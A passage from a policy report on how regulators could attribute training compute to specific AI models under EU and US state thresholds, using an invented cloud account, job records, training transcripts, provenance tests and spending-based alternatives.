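With an excess of only 0.2, most of the open questions in the annex can change the result:

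- Without rollouts, the total is 9.0.
- If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the total is 8.8. Publishing just 15% of it would be enough to get below 10, if each token took the same compute.
- Steps lost in crashes probably don't count, so the total also falls below 10 if crashes wasted more than 3.3% of the main run.

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, which would give a total of 8.8. The Commission followed recital 111 instead, so this model is presumed to have systemic risk.

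A developer that had planned all of this work would have to notify the Commission before pretraining began. One that added the reinforcement learning later might not expect to cross the threshold, because the synthetic data and the two pretraining stages come to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total passes 10 × 10^24 about 89% of the way through the reinforcement learning. The Commission wants the total to two significant figures, so the notification would give 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP as 1.0 × 10^25. A total of 9.96 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, would round to the same figure.

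Under the one-third test, the developer becomes a provider of the other firm's model if the original training took less than 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6 trillion training tokens for a model with 50 billion parameters. The account may therefore include work on a second model for which the developer has legal duties. The GPU-hours aren't enough to determine whether it does, because the original training happened elsewhere.

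### The same account in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains a definition that New York and Illinois share. Under it, the three rows that change the model's parameters again total 7.6. The definition mentions reinforcement learning, so it probably also covers rollouts, which raise the total to 8.8. Training the reward model might add 0.1. Which of these totals is used has no legal effect for this account, since even the full 15.7 is less than a sixth of the American threshold.

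It does matter for an account ten times as large. The developer's model then has a total of 76 without rollouts and 88 with them. The synthetic data would add 14, and the result of 102 is just over the threshold. The better reading of the Californian text leaves synthetic data out, so the model would not be a frontier model, but the developer would be relying on an interpretation that no court has confirmed. (If rollouts don't count, the synthetic data no longer decides the matter, because 76 plus 14 is only 90.)

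Two other uncertainties in California's text are just as large. If the developer recomputed every activation during training, a literal count would raise the 76 by a third, to 101, without any rollouts or synthetic data. If the developer counted each combined multiplication and addition as one operation, the 88 would fall by half, to 44.

The abandoned run could also matter if the developer had resumed from its checkpoint, because 88 plus 15 is 103. None of these questions would matter for the larger account in the EU, because its total of 102 is ten times the threshold there and stays far above it under every plausible reading.

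| Rule or method | This account | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, without rollouts | 7.6 | 76 |
| The same, with rollouts | 8.8 | 88 |
| The same, with rollouts and synthetic data | 10.2 | 102 |
| EU guidelines | 10.2 | 102 |
| EU guidelines, if the abandoned run counts | 11.7 | 117 |
| Perfect training detector | 12.8 | 128 |
| Casper and colleagues | 14.8 to 15.1 | 148 to 151 |
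| Whole account | 15.7 | 157 |

The total under Casper and colleagues' standard varies with how many of the evaluations were purely for safety, but it is within 6% of the whole account. A cloud provider's figure would therefore be a fairly good estimate under that standard. The same figure would be 54% too high under the EU's rules and 78% too high under California's, with rollouts included.

### A perfect training detector

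If the cloud provider also had a program that told training from inference perfectly, the program would count the synthetic data, rollouts and evaluations as inference, for a total of 2.9, and everything else as training, for 12.8.

Neither the EU nor California uses the detector's figure. It includes 5.2 that the EU doesn't count (the ablations, the abandoned run, the reward model and the other firm's model) and misses 2.6 that the EU does count (the synthetic data and rollouts). If the developer had used only 0.4 on ablations instead of 3.0, the detector's figure would have exactly matched the EU total of 10.2, and a regulator might have concluded that the method worked.

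A better classifier would hardly help. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the detector's total would be 12.7 instead of 12.8.

### Comparing the invoice with the developer's figure

A regulator with both the invoice and the developer's declared total of 10.2 may want to check whether they are consistent. The cloud provider knows the GPU-hours almost exactly but may have to guess the utilisation. If average utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the account's total is between 11.8 and 19.6. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which would widen the estimate to between 7.9 and 23.6.

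The developer's figure is uncertain too. With the Commission's 30% margin, if the developer reports 10.2, the true total could be from 7.1 to 13.3.

The regulator would most like to know the difference between the two figures, because it is the compute that the developer claims was not part of this model. Its central estimate is 5.5. With 30% to 50% utilisation and the Commission's margin, the difference could be as high as 12.5, enough for a second model above the EU threshold. It could also be negative, which would mean that some of the model's compute came from outside the account or that one of the estimates was wrong.

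Those extremes assume that the two errors are unrelated. If the developer also calculated its total from GPU-hours, both figures depend on the same utilisation, and a mistake in it changes both by the same proportion. At 30% utilisation, the account contains 11.8 and the model's total is about 7.7, but the model's share is still 65%. It is therefore better to compare hours first. The developer would report that 7.2 million of the 11.0 million GPU-hours went to the model, and the regulator could check that claim against job logs without knowing the utilisation. The regulator would need the utilisation only afterwards, to determine whether the model was above or below the threshold.

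A gap between the two totals is weak evidence of other work on the account. The account's 15.7 is 1.54 times the declared 10.2. Erben and colleagues found an average factor of 1.4 between hardware-based and design-based estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a regulator could attribute the whole gap to measurement error and never learn about the ablations. For two estimates of the same training, Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean, which would be 12.7 here. That figure has no meaning under any of the rules, because the invoice and the declaration cover different work.

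Assuming equal utilisation in every row also makes the cloud provider's estimate look more accurate than it would be. Suppose the training rows ran at 40% but the three rows that only generate or read text ran at 10%, the geometric midpoint of the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. The same work would then take 17.1 million GPU-hours instead of 11.0 million. A provider that assumed 40% throughout would report 24.4, although the actual number of operations would still be 15.7.

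The Commission tells developers to apply the hardware formula separately to each period in which the number of chips was constant, and to add up the results. Applying the formula separately to each stage, with that stage's utilisation, would remove most of this error. The developer can do that, but someone who has only the invoice doesn't know when one stage ended and the next began. Even the developer may have trouble if it ran evaluations on chips that were also training, because utilisation can't currently be measured for more than one process on a chip, according to Erben and colleagues.

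### Can a developer use the margin to leave things out?

On a literal reading, the 30% margin would allow the developer to knowingly leave out the synthetic data generation. If the developer's total is 10.2 and it reports 8.8, the true figure is only 16% above the reported one, so the report is accurate enough.

The Commission probably did not intend this, because the margin is for figures that are hard to obtain, and the developer has already measured the row it deliberately omits. The duty to notify also depends on whether the model's actual total exceeds 10, not on the reported figure. But a regulator that later found the omission might struggle to prove it was deliberate, especially if the developer had estimated the compute before training and the plans for synthetic data had changed since.

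Erben and colleagues proposed letting developers leave operations out of their detailed tracking if those operations together used less than 20% of the training compute, although the regulator could still ask for them. The synthetic data in this example is 14% of the EU total, so it would qualify. The allowance makes sense for a model at 40, where it can't change the result, but using it for a model this close to the threshold would be a mistake. The Commission's annex has no such allowance.

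### What the invoice proves by itself

A regulator could be sure from the invoice, without the developer's help, that no model trained entirely on this account reached the American threshold of 100. Even if every chip had run at full speed for all 92 days, the account's total would be at most 39 with 16-bit numbers, or 79 with 8-bit numbers.

The invoice alone can't show whether any model exceeded the EU threshold. The whole account falls below 10 only if average utilisation was under about 25%, which is possible but lower than one would expect from a well-run cluster. At higher utilisation, the account could have been used to train a model above the threshold, but training two unrelated models with totals of 5.1 each, alongside the same experiments, would have produced exactly the same bill.

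The ceiling also holds only if all of the work ran on that account. If the developer had done its main pretraining on a second cloud, the first provider's invoice would cover only 9.7. A regulator might take that as proof that the model was below the EU threshold, even though its EU total would still be 10.2. Buying the synthetic data from another company's online service would have a similar but smaller effect, reducing the account's total by 1.4 without changing the EU total.

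### Four facts that would settle the count

The regulator wouldn't need the developer's code or its training data to calculate the total. It would need answers to four questions:

1. Which runs led to the released model, and from which checkpoint did each one start? This removes the ablations and the other firm's model, and shows whether the developer reused anything from the abandoned run.
2. How many active parameters does the model have, and how many tokens did it process in each stage? With 100 billion parameters and about 12.7 trillion training tokens, the design-based formula gives the 7.6 directly. The 6 trillion rollout tokens give the other 1.2.
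3. Which generated data did the developer train on, what model wrote it, how much did the developer discard, and is any of it public? In this account, the answer determines whether the EU total is 8.8 or 10.2.
4. What work for the model happened outside the account? This includes other clouds, the developer's own machines, purchased outputs and any training behind a checkpoint that the developer started from.

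None of these answers requires an estimate of utilisation, the least certain number in the hardware method. The regulator could then use the GPU-hours to check the declared total. The declared work in this example would need at least 2.9 million GPU-hours at full 16-bit speed, and the account has 11.0 million, so the claim is possible. A developer that declared the same work on an account with 2 million GPU-hours must have used 8-bit numbers or done some of the work elsewhere.

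The European Commission can demand information of this kind. According to its *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that developers must provide on request covers the model's architecture, training process and computational resources. Openly released models can be exempt from this requirement unless they have systemic risk, so a developer that put its total at 8.8 might use that disputed figure to claim the exemption.

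Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 29 August 2026. The requests are legally binding, and developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. One set concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and summaries of training data. The article mentions no questions about compute totals.

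## What would make attribution reliable, or unnecessary?

A developer could answer most of the regulator's questions about the invented account if it had recorded which checkpoint each job started from and which one it produced. Cloud records don't include this link, and none of the laws described so far expressly requires developers to record it. Such records would let an outsider divide an account's compute between models. The alternative is to choose a threshold that can be applied without dividing the compute this way.

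### A record for each job

Hashes could provide the link. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different one, so a hash identifies a checkpoint without revealing its parameters. For the continued pretraining in the invented account, a record might look like this:

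| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Cloud job or reservation number | The number on the provider's invoice |
| Chips and time | 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s, with 16-bit numbers |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash of the pretrained model |
| Resulting checkpoint | Hash of the model after the job |
| Work done | 100 billion active parameters; 1.7 trillion tokens trained on, none generated |
| Data | Hash of the dataset, and the number of any job that generated part of it |
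| Purpose, written before the job starts | Continued pretraining |

An auditor could check a set of these records in four steps:

1. Add up the hours. All the jobs, plus any idle time, should come to the 11.0 million GPU-hours on the invoice. If they don't, the developer has left something out.
2. Trace the released model back. The auditor finds the job that produced its checkpoint, then the job that produced that job's starting checkpoint, and continues until reaching random parameters or another firm's model. A merged model has several parents, and the auditor follows each of them.
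3. Recalculate the FLOP. The design-based formula gives 1.02 × 10^24 for the job above, which implies 41% utilisation. A result of 5% or 95% would suggest that the tokens or the hours are wrong.
4. Compare a sample of jobs with the cloud provider's own logs, such as which machines exchanged data and when.

Such records would make it easy to sort the four fine-tuning attempts for Olmo 3. All four would have the same starting hash but different resulting hashes, only one of which leads to the released model. An auditor could exclude ablations in the same way, whatever the developer calls them, because their checkpoints are not ancestors of the release. To get the total for all branches, the auditor would start from the base model and follow every job that descends from it.

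The purpose field matters only where a rule depends on purpose, such as the EU's exclusion for purely diagnostic work. If the developer later trains on an evaluation's outputs, the training job's data field should refer to that evaluation.

The developer writes the records, so it could falsify them. The law could at least stop it from rewriting them after a dispute begins, by requiring it to deposit a hash of each record with the cloud provider or the regulator on the day the record is finished. That wouldn't prevent the developer from making a false entry at the time.

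Casper and colleagues propose a less detailed record, an itemised accounting report. For each distinct activity in data curation, pretraining, fine-tuning or testing, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, and give its cost and compute with the calculations behind them. The developer would also have to justify its estimates, any use of open resources, and any claim that the work served only to reduce risks. They compare this with the reports companies send to financial regulators, which help officials spot problems and make companies more careful.

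In the invented account, a developer could report a total of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP without revealing that it had left out synthetic data. An itemised report would list that data separately, with its 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the reason for excluding it. The dates of the work would also matter, because Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may still want to count open resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before development began.

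Casper and colleagues accept that some research can't be assigned cleanly to one model, and that sending the details in these reports to a regulator creates a security risk. The reports would also list activities without the links between checkpoints, so an auditor would still have to trust the developer about which fine-tuning run it kept.

### Training transcripts

A developer could also be asked to prove that its training really led from one checkpoint to the next. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system for this, designed for governments that don't trust the companies or countries they are inspecting. It would work as follows:

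1. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. This contains the data in the order of use, the settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the matching transcripts.
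4. The inspector repeats a few short segments of the training and checks that each one ends close to the saved checkpoint. The match can't be exact, because hardware introduces small random differences.
5. If the transcript passes, the inspector can use it to work out how much compute the run took.

To protect trade secrets, the inspector would do the re-running on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

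This would label nearly all the training on an account. Shavit points out that developers would have to keep transcripts for small runs as well, because without one nobody can tell whether a fragment of a model came from an ablation or a large pretraining run. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh parameters, which matters for cumulative totals. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce. Continued pretraining starts from a trained checkpoint, so a compute law would also have to allow runs that start from a checkpoint with its own transcript.

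The number of inspections seems manageable. For an owner of 100,000 H100 chips and a threshold close to 10^25 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run. For a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^26, 60 would be enough. These figures assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and they apply to runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch smaller excesses, an inspector would have to set a lower threshold and check more chips. Random inspection can find a run like the one in the invented account, which is only 2% over the line, but inspectors would need the transcript to establish how much compute it used.

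Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper ways to check a transcript, so that a verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the training. Their protocol combines four checks:

- **The starting point.** The developer calculates a hash of its dataset and uses it to generate both the initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single item would change the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a different dataset that fits the finished model.
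- **Short-term memory.** Just after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage unusually well, and then partly forgets it. The verifier runs the saved checkpoints on a sample of the data to see whether this improvement comes at the right time.
- **The distance between checkpoints.** An unusually large change in the parameters can mean that the developer joined two runs together or trained on extra data.
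- **Re-running.** The verifier repeats any segment that looks suspicious.

With a 1% sample of the data, the two new checks, on the starting point and on memory, use 1.3% as much compute as the training. For the main pretraining run in the invented account, that is about 55,000 GPU-hours, or $110,000 at $2 an hour. Re-running segments and storing checkpoints cost extra, and each checkpoint can take terabytes for a large model.

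The evidence comes from small models. Choi and colleagues did their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. That training takes about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters, where the memory effect was clearer. The checks exposed joined runs, invented checkpoints and claims to have used more data than the developer had.

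Under a compute threshold, a developer is more likely to lie in the other direction and claim that it trained on less data than it did. The memory check can't find data that the verifier doesn't know about. Re-running a segment can, if the verifier picks the right one, and in the experiments it revealed additions as small as 5% of a segment's data. Ten segments chosen at random would include at least one with hidden training 89% of the time if a fifth of the segments had it, but only 10% of the time if one in a hundred did. Missing such rare additions is a serious problem for someone looking for a small amount of forbidden data. It matters less for a compute count, because adding 50% more data to one segment in a hundred raises the run's total by only 0.5%.

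Reinforcement learning is a much larger gap. The model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't fix the data and its order in advance, and the protocol doesn't apply. In the invented account, transcripts could support the two pretraining stages, which make up 7.0 of the EU total of 10.2 (in units of 10^24 FLOP). A regulator would have to rely on other records for the remaining 3.2, which went to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even for ordinary training, neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues claim to have a method provably secure against a determined cheat.

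### Testing whether one model descends from another

A trained model's parameters also contain evidence of where they came from. Training starts from random numbers, and if two models started from different ones, their parameters don't correspond one to one, even if their developers used the same data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test based on this. The test reorders the units inside one model's layers, in a way that doesn't change its behaviour, and compares each reordered copy with the other model. If the models have a common ancestor, the original order matches far better than the reordered ones. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match this close if the models were unrelated.

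Zhu and colleagues' test detected that Llemma was derived from Llama 2, even though Llemma's developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount. The test can therefore work on modifications larger than the EU's one-third limit. A developer could defeat this version by reordering the model's units. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after such changes, although it doesn't give exact p-values.

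*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also compares parameters, after removing a pattern shared by all trained models of the same general design. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file, instead of 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The tool can also estimate the proportions in which a developer merged several models, and for one merge it came within 0.011 of the published values. Such estimates could help in the EU, where the compute behind every model in a merge counts.

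Most such tests can't determine which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model in two unrelated ways to make A and B, and B serves as the third model. The changes from the base to A and from the base to B point in unrelated directions, so their overlap is about 0. The changes from A to the base and from A to B both involve undoing A's fine-tuning, so their overlap is about 0.7 if the two fine-tunes were equally large. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent.

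If the developer won't hand over the parameters, a tester can query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they predict the same next token. Unrelated models are used to estimate how often this would happen by chance. According to the paper, the test weakens after heavy further training.

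| Test | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' parameters | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' parameters | No errors on two small benchmarks or in 10 comparisons of public models |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the parameters | 13 of 13 parents right; no false matches in 107 comparisons |
| Li and colleagues | Parameters of three related models | Right parent in 95.3% of cases |
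| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | 90% to 95% of reported matches correct; found 80% to 90% of related pairs |

Perfect scores on small samples are weaker evidence than they look. A method with no false matches in 107 comparisons could still have a true false-match rate of nearly 3%. Thakur and Khoury's comparison with seven unrelated public models can't by itself support a p-value below one in eight. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from model descriptions on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and some of those descriptions may be wrong. Their method is also less accurate (82.4%) at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. This distinction often matters more for a compute total, because the single-line total includes a parent's training but not a sibling's.

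Developers should keep a record of the order of their training data, because another query-based test works only if the tester knows it. Data from late in training leaves a stronger trace in a model than data from early in training, and this pattern persists in the model's descendants. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports p-values of about 10^-8 or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Methods that need less information can be much weaker. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares only single-token outputs and identifies the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) does better, matching 76 modified models to the right one of six base families by how they handle refusals, but choosing between six families is much easier than placing a checkpoint within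 one.

Distillation normally leaves no such trace in the parameters, because the student starts from its own random numbers, so tests for it look at behaviour. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) names a teacher only if two separate sets of prompts point to it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for the effects of a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's outputs, and its rate of false accusations matched the intended rate. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, compares the suspect with models that its researchers distilled or trained independently. It separated the two groups completely. A regulator could use tests like these to find purchased training data that a developer hadn't declared. But the EU total depends on how many tokens the teacher generated, including those the student never saw, and detecting distillation doesn't reveal that number.

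Descent tests have the same limitation for ordinary training. They can confirm a link between two checkpoints, but they can't measure how many FLOP it took to get from one to the other. They are most useful for checking specific claims in a job record. In the invented account, an auditor could compare the released model with the last checkpoint of the abandoned run to see whether the developer had reused it. If so, the EU total would rise from 10.2 to 11.7. But if both runs had started from the same random numbers, the test might show a link even though the second run reused no training.

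### Reports signed by the chip

Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the developer's records. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about what it has run, and anyone can check that the signature came from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these statements could cover the amount of compute, the data and the training techniques without exposing the model. To attribute compute to a model, the chip would have to sign the number of operations together with the hashes of the starting and resulting checkpoints. A signed number of operations alone would measure usage more exactly than an invoice does, but it would not identify the model being trained.

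Ansari rates billing records as deployable today, but on-chip compute metering as still needing research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and memory use, but they were designed for debugging, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If that work had started in 2026, the meters would be common between about 2032 and 2034.

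In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version might come sooner. It would place a separate secure processor next to an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. This protection is necessary because anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false reports. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test this version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use.

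Their proposed registry of chip activity doesn't need new chips. In what they call "compute accounting", outsiders verify as many of the registry's entries as they can, and the data centre's operator then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The closer a model is to the threshold, the more outsiders have to verify. If the developer in the invented account declared 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, another 1.2 × 10^24 would take the model to the EU threshold. That would take about 850,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, so the auditor would have to explain all but 8% of the account's GPU-hours. For a model declared at 4.0 × 10^24, the auditor could leave 38% unexplained.

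### Who could ask for these records?

The EU has the strongest existing legal basis for requiring developers to document their training compute. Annex XI to the AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to include the training time and the computing resources used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations. Except for some open models, this requirement applies well below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it also covers developers who claim to be under that threshold.

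However, such a developer can use the guidelines' narrower sense of training compute. On the natural reading, it then only has to document the compute for parameter updates. In the invented account, that is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the synthetic data and the rollouts that determine the outcome. The Commission could close this gap by asking for both the narrower and the broader total, along with the starting checkpoint of each training stage.

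From 2028, an auditor's access to materials in Illinois should include job logs and checkpoints. But the audits cover only companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers, and assess whether those companies follow the law's safety duties. An auditor may therefore have no reason to recalculate a model's compute. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register helps companies find auditors and gives people somewhere to report misconduct, but it doesn't create new records to audit.

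The American laws would work better if the duty to keep records began at a lower threshold than the duties it helps to enforce. A developer whose compute spending could plausibly have been enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP might have to keep job records even if it believes none of its models reached that total. New York's new office, which can consider additional reporting requirements, seems best placed to try this without new legislation, although its rules might not reach companies the law doesn't already cover.

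### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Lawmakers could avoid most of this work by basing the rules on a company's size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, and suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

A threshold on a developer's total research and development compute spending, say $1 billion a year, could be much easier to apply than one that requires attributing compute to a specific model. OpenAI's research and development compute cost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than $250 million on theirs. Each figure could be wrong by half without moving any of these developers across the threshold. The result also wouldn't depend on chip utilisation or on how much of the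 money went to ablations, rollouts or abandoned branches.

A spending test has its own accounting problems. Companies that own their chips have to spread the cost over several years, and can do so in different ways. They also use the same machines for research and for customers, and may be able to choose where to record the cost of serving free users or employees who use the company's own model. In joint projects, it can be unclear whose spending counts. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, to stop them from splitting the work between legal entities. Accountants already deal with similar problems in research tax credits and corporate groups, and audited accounts are much easier to obtain than training logs.

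Revenue is even simpler to measure, but it is a worse indicator of what a company is building. A new laboratory can raise several billion dollars and train a very large model before it has any customers. California's $500 million revenue test doesn't avoid the difficulties of counting compute, because it applies only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers, which depends on how much compute they used in training.

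A third approach is to set the threshold by cluster size, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. This suits a cloud provider's records best, because the provider knows exactly how many chips it has connected. But the threshold would also cover clusters that only run models for customers, and a developer could stay below it by training more slowly on a smaller cluster or by splitting the work across several.

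### Counting a family of models

Casper and colleagues leave open how regulating model families would work. A family could be all the models one developer has built from the same pretraining run. Its compute total would include every branch, so nobody would have to decide which product a shared stage belonged to or which of four fine-tuning attempts to count. The EU's lifecycle rule may already have this effect.

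A family count still requires deciding whether to include rollouts, synthetic data and ablations on separate test models. It also requires deciding which models belong to the family. A student model that learns from a family member's outputs shares no parameters with it, but may have many of the same abilities. A family's total can also only grow. A base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold after twenty updates of 10^23 FLOP each, even if each update were a separate product and none was much more capable than the base.

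The definition also has to be limited to one developer's work. On the rough estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 and the two Composer models together took about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If they counted as one family, Moonshot's total would include training that Cursor did and that Moonshot might not know about.

### Why keep a count for each model?

The main reason is that many of the duties concern particular models. A company above a spending threshold may release a flagship chatbot and a dozen small models for tasks such as transcribing speech, and somebody has to decide which of them need a full risk assessment or a transparency report. A regulator could use capability tests for this, or require a company to assess its most capable model in each period, but compute is the only measure that a developer can estimate before the model exists.

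A company's size is also an imperfect guide to whether it can build something dangerous. On the earlier assumptions about price and utilisation, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A company could do that while spending less than $1 billion a year, so a test based only on spending would miss it. This is a strong objection if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability, but a weaker one if the aim is to cover the companies at the frontier, which spend several times as much.

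| Basis for the threshold | Attribution problems removed | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with job records | Ablations, siblings and discarded attempts | Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are hard to verify; work done elsewhere |
| Model family | Siblings and discarded attempts | Rollouts, synthetic data and ablations; where the family ends |
| Developer's R&D spending | Dividing compute between models; utilisation | Joint projects; research or customer service; small developers |
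| Developer's revenue | All counting of compute, if used alone | Joint projects; companies without customers |
| Cluster size | All counting of past use | Several clusters; clusters that only serve customers |

A law could also combine the two main approaches by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development or has a model that exceeds 10^26 FLOP. At the same prices, a company that spends less than $70 million on compute would need more than 40% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers. Regulators would therefore need to divide accounts' compute among models only for companies between these two spending levels, such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Job records from companies like these would be worth having.

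With the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the middle group would start at about $7 million and include many more companies. The group's lower limit also fails for a company that builds on another firm's checkpoint, as Cursor did, because someone else paid for part of the model's compute.
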